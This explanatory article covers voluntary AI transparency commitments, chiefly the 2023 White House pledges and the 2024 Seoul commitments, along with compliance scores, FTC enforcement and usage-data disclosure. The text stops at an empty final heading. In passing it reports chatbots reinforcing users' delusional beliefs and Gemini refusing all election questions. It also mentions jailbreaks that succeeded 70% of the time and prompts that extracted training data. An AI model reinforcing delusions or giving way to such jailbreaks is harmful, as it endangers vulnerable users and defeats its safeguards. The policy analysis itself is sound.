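# Voluntary transparency commitments by AI developers: what they disclose, and whether they cover how people use AI

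## What a voluntary transparency commitment is and what it can disclose

A voluntary transparency commitment is a company's public promise to disclose facts about its products. A government has negotiated or endorsed the promise, but no statute requires the company to make it. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers have made such promises since July 2023, when seven of them agreed to eight commitments with the White House. The seven included OpenAI (which makes the chatbot ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Canada, the G7 group of industrial countries and a 2024 summit in Seoul later produced their own lists of commitments.

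Nearly all of these promises concern the models, the trained systems behind chatbots. They cover what the models can do, where they fail and what the developer did to make them safe. They hardly mentioned the people using the models until February 2026, when developers at a summit in New Delhi agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about real-world use, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

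### Between company policy and law

Voluntary commitments have a longer history in environmental policy, and the terms used there also apply to AI. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, written for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) sorted these commitments by how much public authorities take part. In a unilateral commitment, the industry sets its own targets, decides what counts as compliance, and announces the result to customers and staff. In a public voluntary scheme, a public body writes the standard and firms choose whether to adopt it. In a negotiated agreement, industry and public authorities write the text together.

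An AI developer's own safety policy is a unilateral commitment, which the developer can rewrite whenever it likes. A government-backed commitment belongs with the schemes and agreements because a public authority helped write it or endorsed it, so a government would know if a company backed out.

Governments usually give something in return for voluntary commitments. In the European agreements that Börkey and Lévêque studied, the authority generally agreed to hold back new legislation unless the voluntary effort missed its target. The 2023 promises instead anticipated regulation. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

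A statute specifies who must disclose information, and companies that refuse face a penalty, which is the clearest difference from a voluntary commitment. Britain's Digital Economy Act of 2017, for instance, lets the national statistics office require businesses to submit data through surveys. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, offer it as a model for AI. They regard voluntary disclosure as less burdensome and more flexible, but dependent on goodwill, so a government may get the most information from the companies that view it most favorably.

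According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a company can sign a voluntary commitment and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Its signature alone may lead the public to believe that something has changed. Wang, Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods before lawmakers require one, and let countries with very different legal systems ask for the same thing.

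### Capabilities, limitations, safety measures and use

A commitment can ask a company (its signatory) for four kinds of content.

Capabilities are what a model can do, including abilities its developer would prefer it lacked. Under the 2023 text, companies commit to testing whether their systems can help someone find and exploit software flaws. A developer that publishes the result discloses a capability, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

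Elections illustrate the other three. In early 2024, a group called the AI Democracy Projects found that leading chatbots gave out wrong voter registration details and sent people to the wrong polling places. Those errors are a limitation. Soon afterwards, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world, which is a safety measure. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm before customers can use it, is also a safety measure.

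Outsiders did not know how many people had been asking Gemini about elections, or what they wanted to know. Without figures on use, nobody could judge whether Google's block on election questions mostly stopped false information or mostly kept people from learning how to vote. Nicholas (2024) gives this example in *Grounding AI Policy*, a paper for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, and calls the public's ignorance about how people use AI the "use case information gap".

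Companies can meet the 2023 text's request to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" without reporting any observations of how people use their models. Advice on what a model is good for is enough, and a company can write that before the model has any customers.

### Test results and real use: the case of medical questions

A developer that wants to know how well its model handles medical questions can assemble a few thousand with agreed answers, run them through the model, have the replies graded by doctors or against a marking scheme, and publish a score. This method has the advantages that anyone with the same questions can repeat the test and that the developer can run it before release.

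Suppose the model gets 2% of the answers wrong. If a thousand people each ask it one medical question a week, it gives about twenty wrong answers a week. If ten million do, it gives about two hundred thousand. (These numbers are illustrative, and real patients will ask messier questions than the ones in the test.) The score is the same in both cases, though a health ministry would care a great deal about the difference. The score also doesn't show whether the person asking has chest pain or is doing homework, or whether they saw a doctor afterwards.

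Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the share of personal conversations with Claude rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. People moved from business letters and slide decks toward emotional support, investment advice and medical questions, perhaps because doctors' offices are closed or because people have more time to worry. A public health official would want to know about this shift, which only records of use can reveal, not tests of the model.

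Figures on use can also fail to show why people used a product. Nicholas imagines that someone falls seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice about a disease, and that health officials ask the company how often people use the chatbot to diagnose that disease. The company could count the conversations that mention the disease, but it would struggle to tell which users were worried about their own symptoms, which were just curious, and which had read about the case in the news and wanted to see whether the chatbot would repeat its mistake.

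### Levels of information about use

Usage data are records of what users ask, what the system answers and what users do next. A company can release anything from a single statistic to the conversations themselves. Releasing more lets policymakers learn more but increases the risk to privacy.

The number of users or volume of requests is the coarsest figure a developer can disclose. It indicates how widely a product is used and how fast it is growing, which helps an agency decide where to assign its researchers, though Stein and colleagues suspect a survey might work just as well. The number of users can also matter legally, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users to share certain data with researchers. Lawyers have debated whether a large enough chatbot would qualify.

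Developers can also disclose shares of use by task, sector and country. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations with Claude, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sample. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report from September 2025 put coding at more than half of all use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide. A labour ministry can use such figures to see which occupations to watch, and an economist can use them to compare regions that took up AI early with those that did not.

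Breakdowns by sector can also reveal a weakness that many firms share. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruitment. If many employers screen applications with the same few systems, a bias in one system affects the same applicant at every firm that uses it. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold these figures, since competitors could use them to find gaps in the market. Each company's figures also cover only its own customers, so a government would need figures from several companies to understand use across the country.

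Figures on attempted misuse and enforcement would cover how often users seek forbidden help, how often the system refuses, and how many accounts the company warns or closes. The US standards agency NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Tests before release mostly help estimate severity, while counts of attempts would help estimate probability, and so help a government decide which of many feared dangers to spend money on.

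*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that developers who keep control of their models monitor them for policy violations, but found little evidence that they share summaries of what they see. Some information has come from WildChat, an academic project outside the companies that offered people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations. When users tried a publicly available jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards), it worked 70% of the time. A published count of closed accounts would need careful interpretation, because a rise could mean more abuse or better detection.

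Signs of harm to users are harder to define and count. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), published in March, presents joint research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional reliance and well-being among ChatGPT users. Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) reports on an analysis of conversation records in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The users in that study were already delusional, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Only the companies have the usage totals needed for that estimate, and they may not have a full count of cases either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team unable to keep up with the millions of messages it searches.

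This level is useful to policymakers because it can reveal harms nobody thought to test for. When children started eating laundry detergent capsules to imitate online videos, the videos were public, so journalists noticed and local health officials could respond. Nicholas points out that if a chatbot recommended something equally strange in private conversations, the public would have much more trouble finding out.

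The most detailed level of disclosure is the conversation records themselves, which include the user's messages, the system's replies, and often metadata such as the time, the model version, refusals, and whether the user asked for a second attempt. Researchers can use these records to investigate questions the company never considered or would have preferred not to ask. The records still leave out the user's circumstances, so a freelancer and a fraudster could send the same request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice. This level is also by far the most intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and sex lives and share their employers' source code. WildChat avoided the worst of this intrusion through data donation, in which users choose to hand over their own records, but its sample therefore includes only people willing to do so.

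### Who is told, who checks, and what failure costs

A developer can disclose the same fact to different audiences. Publication reaches everyone, including critics and competitors, and the reporting commitment in the White House text is a commitment to publish. But the companies would publish test results on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible, since full results could help people misuse the models.

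Developers can give governments information that should not be made public. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, direct access to their models for risk assessments. Developers could share usage figures in a similar way. Stein and colleagues note that payment companies already supply Britain's statistics office with regular aggregated data. The drawback is that citizens have to trust that the exchange happened and that somebody read the results.

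Selected outsiders, usually academics, fall between the two. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. The company conceded that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. The pilot let outsiders set the questions, but they still relied on Anthropic to collect the data and give them aggregate results, which they analysed independently.

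Any commitment can be judged by what the company discloses, to whom, who checks it, and what happens if the company fails to keep it. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments, and that only one of the eight involved telling the public anything, so a company could keep the other seven without leaving any public evidence. As a low-effort remedy, they suggest that each signatory publish, six months after signing, an account of what it did for each commitment.

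Verification, meaning a check by someone outside the company, can make a large difference to a voluntary commitment, as the chemical industry shows. Canadian producers founded a programme called Responsible Care in 1984, after a series of major accidents and under threat of new laws and consumer boycotts. Plants at first reported on themselves, but from 1993 a team of four assessed each plant, two from elsewhere in the industry and two from outside it. The French version began without a recent accident or the threat of a new law and kept to self-reporting, and Börkey and Lévêque expected it to change little. Even in Canada, the harshest penalty was expulsion from the trade association, and the association had never used it as of 1998.

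AI developers that break a voluntary commitment face no set penalty, but they risk bad publicity and may persuade legislators that promises are not enough. They may also face some legal risk in the United States. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that says one thing in public and does another could be engaging in a deceptive practice under consumer law.

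## The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies announced the first commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection (a start-up with its own chatbot), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are not among them, although both signed a different set of commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

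The September group was more mixed than the first. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Scale AI mainly prepares data and tests for other developers. All sixteen companies nevertheless made essentially the same promises:

1. Test models by red-teaming, with both staff and outside experts, for misuse, national security dangers and harms to society such as bias.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards.
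3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
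8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

### What a public report must contain

Under the reporting commitment, a company publishes a report for every significant new model it releases to the public. The report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, any serious weaknesses that affect what the model is suitable for, and a discussion of the model's effects on fairness, bias and other social risks. It should also give the results of the adversarial tests the company used to decide whether the model was fit to release. The red-teaming commitment adds to the report a description of the company's red-teaming and safety procedures.

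The White House text sets no deadline for these reports, so a company could publish one on launch day or six months later, after millions of people have used the model. The text also does not define "significant", prescribe a format, or require an update if a serious flaw turns up after release.

The one explicit exception is for dangerous capabilities, which companies report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Each company decides for itself what is responsible, and it doesn't have to give withheld results to a government or tell readers that it has left anything out. A reader who finds no biological results in a report can't tell whether the company found nothing, found something alarming, or never ran the tests.

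The phrase "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" is the part of the commitment that comes closest to covering how people use AI. In practice it means intended use, not observed use. Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies on their promises, gave the point for appropriate use to any company that published its models' intended uses, and the point for inappropriate use to any company that published unintended or prohibited ones. Cohere earned the first point by naming text generation and similar tasks in its model card. Adobe earned the second with user guidelines listing things customers may not do, and Amazon earned it by stating that its Nova models are not designed to give legal, medical or financial advice.

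### Which releases escape

Several of the promises, including the one on reporting, apply only to models "within scope", and the White House changed that definition between July and September. In July, these promises covered generative models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they cover models that are more powerful overall than the most advanced model the company itself has produced.

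If "current" refers to the moment of release, the two definitions sort new products like this:

| New release | July definition | September definition |
|---|---|---|
| The company's best model so far, and the strongest in the industry | Covered | Covered |
| The company's best model so far, but weaker than a rival's | Not covered | Covered |
| A smaller, cheaper version of the company's best model | Not covered | Not covered |
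| A specialised model that leads in one field, such as biology | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| A new feature, such as memory or web search, for an existing model | Not covered | Not covered |

Under the July definition, a company that always ran slightly behind the leader would never have had to report on anything. The September definition fixed this problem but still leaves out models that can matter a great deal to the public. Developers often serve free users with smaller models because they cost less to run, so a company's most widely used model can fall outside the commitment. Models already on sale when a company signed are also excluded.

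The word "overall" makes specialised models a harder case. A model trained on biological data might be weaker than the company's chatbot at nearly everything but much better at designing proteins. It would probably fall outside the commitments, even though the red-teaming commitment lists biological risks first among the dangers to test for.

The September definition also created a new gap. It compares a new release with the best model a company has *produced*, while the July examples referred to models already *released*. Suppose a developer trains a very powerful model, keeps it for internal use, and sells a weaker one to the public. Read literally, the September text does not cover the weaker model, because the company has already produced a better one. The reporting commitment does not cover the stronger model either, because the company never releases it to the public.

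"Current" could also refer to the day a company signed. On this broader reading, the threshold stays at its 2023 level, and almost any capable new model exceeds it, since many cheap models now outperform the GPT-4 of July 2023. The White House did not say which reading it intended, or whether the September definition also replaced the July one for the first seven companies. A company that wants to skip a report could use either ambiguity to justify doing so.

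Companies sometimes report on models they could arguably have left out. Amazon's documentation for Nova covers the small Micro and Lite models as well as the larger Pro. The definition matters most when a company would rather not publish, because it determines whether a missing report counts as a broken promise.

The September text also contains smaller concessions. Companies red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts, and they consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Both changes make sense for a firm like Salesforce, which handles other businesses' customer data. They also make it easier for a company to explain why it didn't run a test or kept some information private.

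### Who hears about attempts to get around safeguards

Apart from the reporting commitment, the information-sharing commitment relates most directly to what users do. A developer learns something about both the user and the model from a jailbreak attempt. The signatories agreed to work toward sharing information about such attempts, along with information about dangerous capabilities and other risks.

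Only the companies and governments named in the commitment are meant to receive this information. The companies promise only to "engage closely" with civil society groups and academics as appropriate, and the commitment makes no provision for the public. The only concrete obligation is for each company to establish or join a forum where members can develop shared standards. According to the text, that forum can pass on information about attempts to circumvent safeguards, but no company promises to contribute any.

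The results reflect this wording. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies had joined a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But the researchers could find only seven companies in a forum that shared information about risks. For most of the seven, this was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. Nine companies shared non-public information with other companies, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement to share it with the government.

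Meta had claimed credit for the second commitment because it publishes material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues did not count that material, because they gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Publishing is useful, but a company must also share information in other useful ways, such as warning a competitor about a new jailbreak before it spreads, to fulfill the second commitment. Meta, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, still earned three of the four points for information sharing.

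### Scoring the sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, with two to seven per commitment. They based each question on a passage copied from the text. For the promise on weaknesses, for example, they asked whether the company had set up bounties or prizes and whether its existing bug bounty programme covered AI systems. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, which made 480 marks, and the whole team settled disagreements. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

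The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points out of thirty. It earned those points for belonging to the government's consortium, describing what its models can do, and publishing research on safety and on privacy.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
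| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues give both figures for weight security. The figures differ because Palantir gets zero in the paper's discussion and full marks in its score sheet. The overall average is almost the same with either score.

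The 64% average for public reporting combines high scores on the easy parts with low scores on the hard ones. All sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to sell them. Fifteen listed inappropriate uses. Twelve described limitations specific to their own models, and twelve listed appropriate uses. Only seven discussed the model's effects on society. Five published safety evaluations for severe dangers such as biological weapons or child abuse, and five published the results of adversarial testing. Amazon and Google described their adversarial testing methods but not the results, so neither got the point for testing results.

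Anthropic was the only company to satisfy all seven parts. OpenAI, the overall leader, missed two of them, on limitations and appropriate uses.

These figures cast doubt on a more favourable official assessment. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, said in September 2024 that when companies released a major new system they had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report showing their tests. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, quotes the remark and adds that six of the seven original signatories gave her details of their compliance, while Inflection sent only a general statement. Buchanan may well have been right that the documents existed, but most of the sixteen companies had not published the information a reader would need to judge whether a model was dangerous. The White House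 had also not assigned anyone to compare the documents with the promise.

Companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and everyone else averaged 41%. These two patterns, which Wang and colleagues treat as related, come from nearly the same companies, because the forum's six members are the July signatories minus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being a large, well-funded frontier developer. Forum membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two of the questions on information sharing.

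### How far to trust the scores

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. They acknowledge this and note that only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for weight security, where a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Eleven companies scored zero there in the main account, and some of them may have excellent security. But companies could probably disclose more, since each of the three security questions was answered publicly by at least one company without obvious harm.

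The objection mostly doesn't apply to public reporting. If a company promised to publish something about a model that was within scope, and a careful search finds no sign of it, the company has broken its promise. The 64% average for public reporting is therefore better evidence of compliance than the other seven averages.

Some of the marks depended on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%. Two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time, since slightly more than half of the final marks were positive. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which makes it hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy" or "protecting children". The scorers gave credit for constructive steps and deducted nothing for contrary ones, so Meta got the point on children for working with child-protection organisations,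 even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

The average score for watermarking is inflated because half of the sixteen companies did not make models that produce images or audio and received full marks automatically. Four of Cohere's thirteen points came this way. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

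Apple's low score also deserves some caution, because Apple had been a signatory for only about five months when evidence collection ended, compared with more than fifteen months for all the others. It also lost points for incomplete descriptions. Apple reported that it red-teamed its models but didn't name the risks it tested for, and Adobe lost the same point for the same reason.

A company with a high score may also have done the right thing for reasons unrelated to its promise. OpenAI published a long list of GPT-4's possible risks in a system card in March 2023, four months before it made its White House commitments. Many of the companies that did well already had safety teams and a habit of publishing research, so the White House may simply have written down what the leading developers were already doing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because the commitments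 were a better fit for its existing business practices.

The scores can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because they record each company's conduct at one date. A better test would compare each company's practices in June 2023 with those a year or two later, and compare signatories with similar developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. Even that would be imperfect, because other pressures on the industry changed in the same period. The progress reports that Wang and colleagues recommend would help if companies used them to state what they had changed because of the commitments. Anthropic keeps a page that comes fairly close, listing its commitments next to its actions, but readers still have to take the company's word that the commitments led to the actions.

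### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

Critics objected from the start that the commitments were not binding. In a reaction published by CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, its researcher Michael Depp complained that the administration had mostly produced non-binding statements and that going further would require Congress. David Evan Harris, who formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, told a Senate committee in 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". Former insiders warned at the same hearing that the money going into AI would outweigh companies' good intentions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are when money is at stake.

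Four days after the first announcement, a lawyer at Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could enforce the promises. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and a company can violate it by breaking a promise to consumers, whether the promise appears in a contract, a blog post or a speech. The AI companies made their promises publicly at the White House, and several repeated them on their own websites. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers under state law.

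The FTC has treated voluntary pledges this way before. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that advertised its membership had to follow the rules. The FTC has also challenged false claims about following the advertising industry's own code.

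The comparison works better for some of the AI commitments than for others. If a signatory releases its most powerful model yet and never publishes a report, it has broken a specific promise, the breach is easy to see, and a business customer might have relied on getting the information. If the company publishes a report but leaves out its biological tests, it can answer that disclosure would have been irresponsible. If it only spends less on research into bias, the FTC would have to prove that it had stopped "prioritising" the subject, which is close to impossible.

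The Kelley Drye article acknowledges that the commitments leave companies "wiggle room", but argues that the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on an ordinary consumer, not how a contract lawyer would read it. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the companies wanted the ceremony to convince the public that they would test their models and report the results. It would be awkward for them to argue later that the fine print exempted most of their products.

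A deceptive statement must also be material, meaning roughly that it is likely to affect what consumers do, and it isn't obvious that many people choose a chatbot because its maker promised the White House that it would red-team its models. The precedents are weaker than their number suggests. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as the article acknowledges, so courts have had few chances to decide how broadly the argument applies.

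Unlike outside researchers, the FTC can demand internal documents, so it could find out whether the tests took place even if a company published nothing about them. It used that power on OpenAI in 2023. According to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary of the demand by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the agency asked for every public statement OpenAI had made about its products' capabilities and accuracy, everything it had disclosed about their limitations and risks, and any research on how well consumers understood them. The reporting commitment covers much the same subjects. But news of the investigation broke about a week before the White House ceremony, so a broken commitment cannot have caused it.

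### The complaints against OpenAI

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, had asked for an investigation of OpenAI in March 2023, calling GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a danger to privacy and public safety. It added new evidence in July, shortly before the press reported that the FTC was investigating (CAIDP, 2023). In November it filed another 37 pages, drawing attention to "OpenAI's failure to uphold commitments", among other things. CAIDP didn't identify those commitments in its announcement, so it is unclear whether they included the ones made at the White House.

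A second complaint came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, in October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) never invokes the July 2023 commitments, so it does not directly test the consumer-law argument. Miller made it sound like such a test by describing it as accusing OpenAI of failing to meet its reporting commitments under the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023.

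EPIC made two main accusations, and neither depended on the White House commitments. It argued that OpenAI's practices were *unfair* because the company collected personal data from across the internet without consent and released products that gave false and biased answers, causing harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. The FTC may consider established public policy when it judges fairness, and EPIC cited four examples: the executive order, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk management framework from the standards agency NIST, and the OECD's AI principles.

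EPIC also argued that OpenAI's practices were *deceptive*, citing what the company had told users about their data. OpenAI's help pages stated that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, but EPIC pointed to an experiment in which researchers used certain prompts to make ChatGPT reveal megabytes of its training data. EPIC also accused OpenAI of offering people privacy rights they had no practical way to use.

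The choice is understandable, because a factual statement on a company's help page is much easier to disprove than a promise to work toward something, and users are more likely to have read it. EPIC did criticize the safety practices OpenAI published in May 2024 for concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and neglecting accuracy and bias. But it measured them against the four public policies, not against OpenAI's own promise to report on fairness and bias.

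Neither complaint seems to have led to a ruling on the White House commitments, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any signatory for breaking them. It has acted on other claims about AI, announcing actions against five businesses in September 2024. One was DoNotPay, which had promised that its chatbot could provide legal services at the level of a human lawyer, according to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024). Those cases involved claims about paid products, a more familiar kind of deception than breaking a commitment made to the White House.

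States have been more active recently. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks and misled users about ChatGPT's dangers. Later that month, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company about its advertising, data practices and treatment of minors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026). In a case like Florida's, a state could in principle cite a broken White House commitment as evidence of what OpenAI had led the public to expect.

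### Whether the commitments still apply

The promises were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, but no one is responsible for deciding when that has happened. The text doesn't specify whether the regulations must be American, whether a state law would be enough, or whether a law on reporting would end only the reporting promise or all eight. The European Union and some American states have since passed disclosure laws, so a company could argue that the condition has been met at least in part.

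The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not formally end the commitments, which the companies had made separately. The commitments have lost most of their political support. The officials who negotiated them have left office, and the Trump administration signed a different accord with AI companies in September 2026.

The consumer-law argument can still apply after a change of government, because it depends on whether consumers could reasonably believe that a company stands by its commitments. A company that leaves the commitments on its website encourages that belief. If it publicly withdrew from them, it would be hard to accuse it of misleading anyone about its later conduct, though it would have to explain publicly why it no longer wished to test its models and report the results.

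## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list was more international than the White House's. Besides the large American developers and xAI, it included Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Nvidia, the start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

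The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how each handles severe risks from its models, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the details. Each company commits to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also commits to set thresholds for the levels of risk it would find intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risk below each threshold and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

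The Seoul commitments ask companies to state in advance which test results would make them stop developing or deploying a model, whereas under the White House commitments companies reported results after the fact. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company did with what it said it would do. But each company sets its own thresholds, and although governments may give input "as appropriate", nobody has to approve them.

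The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so people can disagree about whether a particular release is covered. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

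### The transparency clause

Companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate.

This exception is wider than the White House's because it also covers commercial secrets, but companies are supposed to weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit. The wording does not make clear whether this weighing applies to both risk and commercial information or only to the latter. If it applies only to commercial information, a company could withhold information over any increase in risk, however small.

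Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help an untrained person with some steps of making a dangerous virus, and that its filters stop nineteen out of twenty such requests. It can safely publish that it ran the evaluation and what it concluded about the threshold. It should keep the prompts that got past the filters from the public but could give them to its government. Whether to publish the 5% failure rate is harder to decide. Publishing it would encourage attackers to keep trying and give competitors a selling point, but it would also help customers and legislators judge how far to rely on the filters. One company might publish the figure and another withhold it, and both could say they had applied the commitments' test for disclosure.

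The text doesn't name anyone to review that decision or require a company to tell readers that it has withheld something. The company also bears the commercial cost of disclosure while other people get most of the benefit, so it has a reason to judge the benefit small.

The channel to trusted actors could make up for some of this, since an official who sees the full results can object to a misleading summary. But the text says companies "should" use the channel, whereas they "will" provide public transparency. It defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, so Google's is the US government, even though its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. Countries with many users but no developers have no particular claim to the information.

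At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What to share before training starts

A frontier training run is expensive and takes a lot of planning, so a company knows a good deal about a model before it exists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) applies the transparency clause to eight kinds of information available at that stage.

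| Information | What others could do with it | Why a company might object |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Testers can reserve staff, and schools and job centres can prepare | Competitors learn when to expect a release |
| Amount of computing power | Regulators can see whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Competitors can estimate costs |
| Training data | Governments can look for warning signs, such as biological sequences | Good data is valuable, and disclosure could support copyright claims |
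| Expected capabilities and risk level | Governments can prepare defences | Competitors learn how good the model may be |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | The public can see that someone is watching for surprises | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner and power supply of the data centre | Governments know where training is happening and can estimate emissions | Details could attract attackers or reveal costs |
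| Security measures | Governments can offer help where defences are weak | Details could help thieves |
| Who will test the model, and with what time and support | Outsiders can judge how serious the testing is | Few objections, since companies often publish this later anyway |

Belfield suggests that a government could check some of this information, because computing power, data and training time together roughly predict how capable a model will be. The government could notice if a company's forecast didn't fit its other figures. This works only if the same reader gets all the figures, so a company can prevent the check by publishing one and keeping the rest secret.

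On security, Belfield sensibly suggests that the company tell the public whether it considers its defences sufficient, and tell its government which of five security levels, defined by the research organisation RAND, it has reached. For five of the eight items, though, Belfield concludes only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another", which the clause already leaves the company to do.

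### Who published a framework

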